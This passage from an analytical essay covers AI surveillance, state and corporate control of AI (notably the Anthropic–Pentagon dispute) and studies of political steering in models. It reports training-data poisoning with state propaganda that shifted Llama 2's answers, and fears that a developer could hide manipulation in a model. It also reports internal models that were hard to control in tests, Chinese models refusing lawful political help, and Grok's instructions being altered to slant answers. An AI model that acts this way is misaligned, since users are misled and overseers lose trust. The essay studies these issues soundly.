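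Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. At 99.99% accuracy about half of the alerts would be genuine, and adding a second, independent check at 99% would achieve about the same. Their better argument is that such accuracy is hard to reach, because citizens change their slang, routes and messaging apps once they learn what the system looks for, and officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already suspects. A regime with a list of names and photographs can therefore find face recognition very useful even if it can't predict who will join the next protest.

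AI lowers the cost of following known opponents much more than the cost of finding out what a population thinks. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that even these savings are uncertain, because the models that sort information for a government are also producing much more information to sort.

### A model of when compliance matters

An invented model shows how much a population's willingness to comply is worth to a ruler at different levels of surveillance. Suppose a person resists if what they expect to gain by it, g, is greater than the expected penalty:

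$$g > p \times s$$

Here p is the chance that the state detects the resistance, and s is the size of the penalty, fixed at 10. The gain g might be hope of change or self-respect. It is normally distributed within each population with a standard deviation of 2, and its average is 6 in a defiant population and 3 in a compliant one.

At p = 0.5, for example, the expected penalty is 5. That is half a standard deviation below the defiant population's average, so 69% of them resist, and one standard deviation above the compliant population's average, so 16% of them resist.

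| Chance of detection | Defiant population: share resisting | Compliant population: share resisting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 53 points |
| 0.95 | 4% | under 0.1% | 4 points |

The difference between the populations is largest under partial surveillance. With weak surveillance most people in both resist, and with near-total surveillance hardly anyone in either does. Raising surveillance from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces resistance by 53 points in the compliant population and 29 in the defiant one. But raising it from 0.2 to 0.95 reduces resistance by 69 points in the compliant population and 94 in the defiant one. Over the full range, the ruler of the defiant population therefore gains more from the technology, as one would expect from Harari's West Bank example.

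This result depends on measuring resistance in percentage points. At a detection chance of 0.95, the defiant population still has about 70 times as many resisters as the compliant one. In a population of ten million adults, that means roughly 400,000 resisters compared with 6,000. If a determined minority can start an uprising, the ruler will care a great deal about that difference.

The model also assumes that people who obey are safe. If q is the chance that the state punishes someone who hasn't resisted, obedience has its own expected cost, and a person resists when

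$$g > (p - q) \times s$$

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the share resisting rises from 69% to 93% in the defiant population and from 16% to 50% in the compliant one. Wrongful punishment therefore removes much of the advantage of ruling a compliant public. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who posted "Good morning!" in Arabic beside a photograph of a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated it as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him. During the pandemic, China's health-code app, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status, put some people into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

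The model's least realistic feature is that people decide alone. In a real protest, each person watches what the others do, and the police can't arrest everyone in a large crowd, so p falls as more people join. A small change in the gain or the penalty can then tip a quiet country into revolt. The model also holds the penalty fixed, but a frightened ruler can raise it. Iran's government put AI cameras on the streets to enforce the hijab law, but the cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand.

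The model also leaves out the people who carry out the punishment. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) commentary *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that China's social control still depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. While that remains true, a ruler needs these people's compliance even more than the general public's. If machines made everyone's cooperation unnecessary, as Forethought fears they could, a compliant public would be of little use to a ruler.

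### Whether collectivism measures compliance

The best evidence for lasting differences between populations comes from Gorodnichenko and Roland (2015), in *Culture, Institutions and Democratization*. They compared countries' individualism scores, from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's surveys, with how democratic the countries were between 1980 and 2010. An individualism score one standard deviation higher was associated with up to four more points on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The association held after they controlled for economic development and the other usual explanations for democracy.

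They also found that autocracies broke down more often in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, and that another autocracy usually followed. So collectivist countries had less democracy, but their dictators were not safer, which weakens the apparent support for the popular argument.

Gorodnichenko and Roland explain this with a model of revolt, in which citizens can sometimes organise well enough to remove a ruler. Collectivists may be better at this, because someone who stays at home when the group has decided to rise up loses the group's respect. Group loyalty can also hold revolt back, as when rival clans distrust one another. Whichever effect is stronger, the model's main result depends on what people expect after a successful revolt. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new autocrats are predatory. If revolts in a collectivist country lead to another autocrat nine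 times in ten, the citizens face a 45% chance of a predator and a 10% chance of democracy. If revolts in an individualist country lead to another autocrat three times in ten, the figures are 15% and 70%. Citizens in both countries would rise against a predatory ruler, because they would have nothing to lose, but the collectivists have good reason to leave a tolerable one in power.

People who tolerate a decent autocrat because the alternative may be worse are making a judgment about risk, and they won't necessarily obey whatever a ruler demands. Hofstede's surveys also measure power distance, the extent to which people accept that power is unequal, which sounds closer to obedience. Gorodnichenko and Roland found that it had no significant or robust effect on how democratic countries were. If autocrats stayed in office because people were ready to obey, one would expect power distance to predict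 autocracy at least as well as collectivism does.

It is also hard to tell whether collectivism leads to dictatorship or the reverse, since decades of dictatorship may teach people to keep close to family and avoid standing out. Gorodnichenko and Roland tried to isolate the effect of culture by using the historical prevalence of disease and differences in blood types between countries, which modern governments couldn't have changed. They rightly advise caution about reading the results as cause and effect, since disease may also affect politics in other ways, such as through poverty. They treat culture as slow to change, but they also cite Inglehart and Welzel, whose work on the World Values Survey suggests that people value individual liberty more as their countries modernise. A trait that shifts within a few generations is weak evidence that a people is naturally suited to AI control.

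People may also comply because of their circumstances. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes China's middle class as heavily dependent on the Communist Party and afraid that political change would destabilise its economic position. Those people might answer a survey about family and duty as Taiwanese shopkeepers do, but behave differently because the party can take away their livelihood. Many Chinese citizens did stop complying in November 2022, when protesters against the COVID lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper in several cities. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The protests were not the only pressure on the government, because the economy was also under strain.

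Morocco scores relatively high on individualism but low on democracy. National scores are also averages, and every country has people far above and far below its average, so a government would learn almost nothing from its national score about which citizens would obey an AI system.

The popular argument therefore starts from two true claims that don't establish its conclusion. AI makes some kinds of monitoring cheaper, and societies differ in ways that last for a while. But collectivism is a poor measure of compliance, and even a good measure wouldn't show that rulers of compliant people gain most, because those rulers already had less resistance to overcome.

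### AI as a tool of companies and the political right

Critics on the left make a parallel argument that AI serves corporations and the right-wing governments allied with them. Like Thiel, they worry about centralisation. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out in *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times, first published in 2023) that Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI and that both are in the business of centralising information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they warn that economic power can turn into political power. Bremmer expects the United States to drift towards a kleptocratic system in which a small group of technology magnates shapes public life for private ends.

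*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes how this could weaken resistance to an authoritarian government. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI, which shrinks the middle class and the unions. In many countries these groups have had both the money and the motive to demand democracy. The savings go to large corporations, which often collaborate with autocrats. Companies also sell surveillance tools to the government. The authorities can use Clearview AI's face recognition to identify protesters, and Palantir's software to combine government and commercial records on one person. Thiel, who called AI communist, co-founded Palantir and has profited from centralised data.

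The corporate part of this argument has good support, because a handful of firms make the strongest models and the chips they run on. The link between a large middle class and democracy is weaker evidence, since it is mostly a correlation and countries with such a class differ from others in many ways. The step from corporate power to right-wing power is weaker still. In the 2018 debate, Thiel himself complained that Silicon Valley was a "one-party state" that leaned left. Owners change their politics, and a company that wants contracts may serve whichever party is in office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that some writers on the left even see giant corporations as proof that socialist planning could work. Centralised AI can serve a party, a shareholder or a president, so we can't infer from centralisation alone which ideology will benefit.

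A claim that right-wing voters are easier for AI to control because they respect order and authority would need the same support as the claim about collectivists. The evidence would have to show that this respect is a stable trait, that surveys measure it, and that people with more of it respond more to an AI system. Technology companies' support for a right-wing government doesn't show any of this.

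### The case that AI strengthens open societies

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that the same technology could spread power out. In a franchise, head office has much of the know-how, including marketing and supply chains, while the local cafe follows a manual. If AI makes that know-how easy to copy, the cafe owner could leave the chain. AI also lets one person do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams working without it. Generative AI has also spread quickly, with 40% of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024.

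These arguments are about firms, and Goldfarb has doubts about using either side's model to draw conclusions about whole political systems. Goldfarb adds that cheap, powerful tools would also help people who want to launch cyberattacks or spread false information. Wide use also doesn't imply wide control, since millions of people can use a chatbot while one company decides how it answers.

A more political version of the case is that chatbots are hard to censor, so they will inform citizens whom dictators want to keep ignorant. Roberts told Truex that commentators had made similar predictions about social media, which turned out to help both protesters and governments. She thinks AI makes censorship easier for now, because a few companies make the best models and China can block the foreign ones. Pan once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When Mao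 Zedong came up, it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information.

Models that anyone can download and modify offer a way around this. Bremmer thinks they are the only way to avoid the future he fears, and mentions engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building a civic model on top of DeepSeek. Their independence is questionable because they are starting with a Chinese company's model, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that outsiders can't easily check such models for hidden constraints.

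Farrell and colleagues describe what is probably the strongest advantage of open societies, that people can object when a system goes wrong. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against a racial group, its members can protest and seek redress with some chance of success, and the employer learns something its own data didn't show. But democracies can give up this advantage. Harari counts several among the countries building surveillance systems of unprecedented reach. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, named mass surveillance and years of personalised propaganda among the tools autocracies could use against their citizens. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals.

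## Who controls the strongest AI systems now

Several groups share control of the strongest AI systems, and none controls every stage. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models available to the public. Other companies own many of the computers the models run on, and governments can ban a model or punish its developer. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for two purposes. The resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of what a developer and a government can do to each other.

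### From training to access

The developer has the most control over a model, but it doesn't always own the computing power it needs. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic rents much of its capacity from larger companies, including Google and Amazon. Most developers also depend on chips from Nvidia. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, which gives it some control over which foreign companies can train a leading model.

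Developers also set the rules for using a model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three kinds of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, software monitors for harmful use and sometimes blocks it, and customers agree to a usage policy.

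Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. The monitoring software can't block anything, and it records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. The usage policy permits uses such as offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce the limits that remain. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so the Pentagon controls the version it already has. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

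Ordinary users have no such independence, because the company running a chatbot can change it or close their accounts at any time. Models that anyone can download are the exception, since nobody can take back the copies. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

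According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

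Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a post on social media. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created that category for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls Hegseth's use of it against Anthropic unprecedented.

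Federal agencies obeyed quickly. The agency that buys technology for much of the government suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed it too. Forethought's coup scenarios depend on machines replacing officials who would refuse an illegal order, but here human officials complied within hours with an order that Lin later found unlawful. However, dropping a software product is a much smaller step for an official than helping to cancel an election, so their obedience is weak evidence of how they would behave in a coup.

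### The argument over a private veto

The government mainly argues that elected leaders should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a similar statement by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department. The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesperson Sean Parnell told reporters, according to WFMD, that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons operating without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic, an unelected company, was demanding a stricter limit than the law.

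There was also a practical argument that a commander needs to know software will work during an operation. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports the appeal judges' finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time to ask for an exception. If so, a company executive could have delayed an urgent military decision.

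Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions but knew better than its customer what Claude could safely do. Amodei argued that the model wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that a promise to use AI lawfully gives weak protection against surveillance, because Congress wrote the existing laws before AI could analyse so much information about so many people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

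The company also complained that it was being punished. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can shop elsewhere, but Hegseth had tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all. If the government can do that whenever a supplier refuses a demand, every supplier has a strong reason to comply. Anthropic later argued in a court petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

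The strength of Anthropic's veto depended on whether the Pentagon could get similar AI from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). One company among many can refuse to take part in a policy without preventing it. If a single company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal could block the policy, and the government's objection would be much stronger. A developer that can refuse surveillance because it threatens democracy could also refuse a lawful order for worse reasons.

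### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin suspended one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. The appeal judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

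Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government had by then retreated from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a secret backdoor, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

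Officials' behaviour made that argument hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful hacking model, and according to news reports the National Security Agency was already using it. Lin also ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that.

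A week later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law was still in force because Lin's judgment didn't cover it, so his post didn't defy her judgment.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld that second designation by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

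The two rulings conflict over the government's motive. They differ less about the technology than they seem to, because they focus on different stages of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't touch a model after delivery and that the Pentagon tests each new one first. Katsas worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivering it. Every developer has that power, and testing may not reveal everything. But if that power alone made a company a security risk, the Pentagon couldn't safely buy from any developer, so the decision depends on whether officials had good reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

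| Government action | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Designation under the 2018 supply chain security law | In force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude and bar its use in defence work |
| Designation under the older military procurement law | Struck down |
| Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Blocked |

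Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment.

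So neither side has complete control. The government can exclude Anthropic from defence work, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars, but the designation gives the government no power over how Anthropic trains Claude. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have come closer to giving the government that power, but he chose the designation instead.

### Voluntary promises and possible laws

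Anthropic and the administration reached an agreement on another subject while they were still in court. On 29 September, four days after the appeal ruling, Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House for the signing of an accord on AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

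The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, those controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

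These promises are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. An independent auditor could still find problems that a company has missed or hidden, so the arrangement may help with accidents. It does much less about political control, because none of the December commitments limits what a president or chief executive may ask a model to do.

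The task force has political interests of its own. One of its vice chairs is Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic "hostile". The administration also has a framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but had not published it when a group of organisations asked it to in September. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes laws on the subject.

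Congress could replace these promises with binding rules. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they would go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
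- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give the government more say over AI than procurement does, which only lets it decide what to buy. A regulator who can block dangerous models could save many lives, but could also block a safe model because its developer had annoyed the president, which is a realistic worry if Lin was right about the government's motives. Whether officials must publish their reasons and whether companies can appeal quickly therefore matter as much as how strict the standards are.

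### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest systems may be unreleased models rather than the ones governments and customers argue about. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

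Keeping a dangerous model inside the company prevents criminals from using it, but it also concentrates control. Pentagon staff can test Claude Gov because Anthropic has to deliver it to them, but nobody outside the company automatically gets to test a model it never delivers. A few executives may decide who can use that model and for what. This is close to the exclusive access that Forethought warned about, although Axios described employees worried about safety, not a plan to take power. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

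Outside auditors and government evaluators would help most here, provided they have access to unreleased models. A law that requires approval only before release would let a company use a model internally for as long as it liked.

### State control in China

Chinese companies also train their own models, but the state has much more power over them. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion have had to submit it for a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The state also restricts access to foreign models.

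A Chinese company may still resist quietly or bargain with officials, many of whom want it to succeed commercially, but it has no reliable way to refuse publicly. Anthropic criticised a minister in the press and sued the ministry, winning in one court and losing in another. A Chinese developer that tried this over military use of its model could not count on independent judges, because the courts answer to the Communist Party.

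The Chinese government's control over AI also has limits. The government depends on private companies for technical skill, and American chip restrictions reduce those companies' computing power. Once a Chinese company publishes a model for download, people abroad can modify it, and Beijing can't easily stop them.

### What parties and movements can do

A political group can influence an AI company without owning it. The Communist Party controls Chinese developers because it controls the state. In the United States, Trump and Hegseth used the powers of their offices against Anthropic and described the dispute in partisan terms. Trump called the company a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". Their power was temporary and the courts restricted part of it, but a party that wins the presidency can seriously harm a developer it dislikes.

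Like-minded people can also gain influence by founding a company. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits on Claude "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its leaders had not won an election, but they had put their beliefs about AI into the terms of a product that the US military wanted. This gave them political influence, whether or not one agrees with their beliefs, and the government was right to notice it.

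Groups outside both government and the AI companies had to rely on persuasion. Many filed briefs in the appeal, and they didn't divide neatly into left and right. According to the docket on Clearinghouse, Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, retired military officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The only outside brief listed as supporting the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. The judges didn't split by party either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both judges who later formed the majority, but a Republican president also appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

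None of these groups got to decide what Claude would do. An outside movement that wants that control has to win over the developer's leaders or the officials who regulate the company, and in the United States both can be replaced.

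## Tests of whether deployed models have been steered politically

Proving that a government or company has slanted a model is harder than slanting one, because slanted answers can have several causes. Someone may have changed the model to serve a political aim. The text it learned from, or the people who rated its answers, may have leaned one way without anyone planning it. Or the model may be agreeing with its user, a tendency called sycophancy. One slanted answer isn't enough to identify the cause, so researchers compare many answers under different conditions.

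### How researchers measure a model's politics

The most common method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements and places the respondent on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates answer before elections. All of them fell in a narrow area to the left of the average member of parliament, wherever their developers were based.

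Barmettler then showed nine leading models official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. One refused almost every time. On the questionnaire, the other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral voted no on 83%. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals alike, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

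This is a good reason not to use a questionnaire score to predict how a model will judge real policies. It is weaker evidence that models are centrists. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public 47 times out of 48, but it may have remembered some of the results, since many had been public for years.

Researchers can also score longer answers, which are closer to normal use. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between +19 and +39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied too much to distinguish that from zero.

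Paired prompts make the same request about matched subjects on the left and right. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity and then Islam. The model listed the harms of Christianity at length, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise specific doctrines and movements instead. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so the difference in treatment is easier to see when the two are compared.

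Phan and colleagues scored paired answers on whether their tone and framing matched and on how much real help they gave. They also ran an existing test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model helps both sides or declines both.

| Model | Matching tone and framing | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% | 82% |
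| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 looks fair in the last column and quite unfair in the first, because a model can help both sides while adding more warnings for one. The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. GPT-5.5 itself scored tone and helpfulness, although the ranking held when other models judged.

Refusal rates are the easiest measure to calculate, but they miss evasive or false answers, and a high rate may only mean that a model is cautious about everything. The methods disagree largely because they measure different things, namely a model's opinions, its tone, its helpfulness and what it leaves unsaid.

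### Whether models lean left by default

Evidence for a left-leaning default comes from dozens of models and several countries' questionnaires. Post-training is the most likely cause. Earlier research that Barmettler reviews found that models start near the centre and that training on human ratings moves them towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people. The lean would then come from the raters and be unintended, though an outsider can't rule out that some developers wanted it.

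In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that this isn't bias. He says models summarise informed opinion, which American conservatives have rejected on subjects such as climate change and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. He is right that a test shouldn't count an accurate answer about the climate as left-wing. But political questionnaires also cover abortion and redistribution, where people disagree about values as well as facts, and expert consensus doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 was gentler with Islam than with Christianity.

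### Training data: state media and planted text

The best evidence on training data comes from Waight and colleagues, whose study also found that commercial models were more favourable to China's leaders in Chinese than in English. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for close matches to articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

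They then trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on ordinary Chinese web text both answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it.

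The experiment shows that state media can slant a model. It can't show how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state media, because their developers don't publish the training data, but there is indirect evidence. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, so those phrases were probably in their training data. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable models tended to be to the government in the local language relative to English. Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the tests on newer models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

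Languages with little text online are especially exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has heavily repressed.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has been unintentional so far, since governments were writing for human readers. Someone could also plant text for models to learn from. In 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a network of over 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites the network as a reason for filtering Russian-language text before training a European model. Developers can collect coordinated propaganda from such sites, but the network's existence isn't evidence that any model's answers changed. Filtering is also a political choice. The case for it here is that Russian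 law punishes people for expressing the opposite view on some topics, so the text that remains online is poor evidence of what Russians think.

### Content rules: refusals by Chinese models

China's rules for AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models refused more than 3%.

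Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less to such gaps than where the developer was based. Language should have mattered most if the gaps came from training on censored Chinese text rather than from instructions to refuse. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect in August 2023, though its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

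Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place, from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta or to two invented towns. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China, a difference that general caution would not explain.

The same models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which tolerates many complaints but removes posts that could mobilise people. The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish the two when asked to classify the requests.

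Comparing Chinese with American models gave weaker evidence. The Chinese models refused more often, and the gap was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But there were only eight models, and about a quarter of the ways to split them into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared without the two most permissive American models. The case for a political pattern therefore depends on comparing how the same model responds to different requests.

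### Operator instructions: Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into his social network X. Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too "woke" and promised to fix it, so the motive for any political steering is unusually clear.

The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation, to Grok and repeated them under the standing instructions that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how one answer changed. Under the instructions of 16 May 2025, Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and under those instructions it answered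 that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

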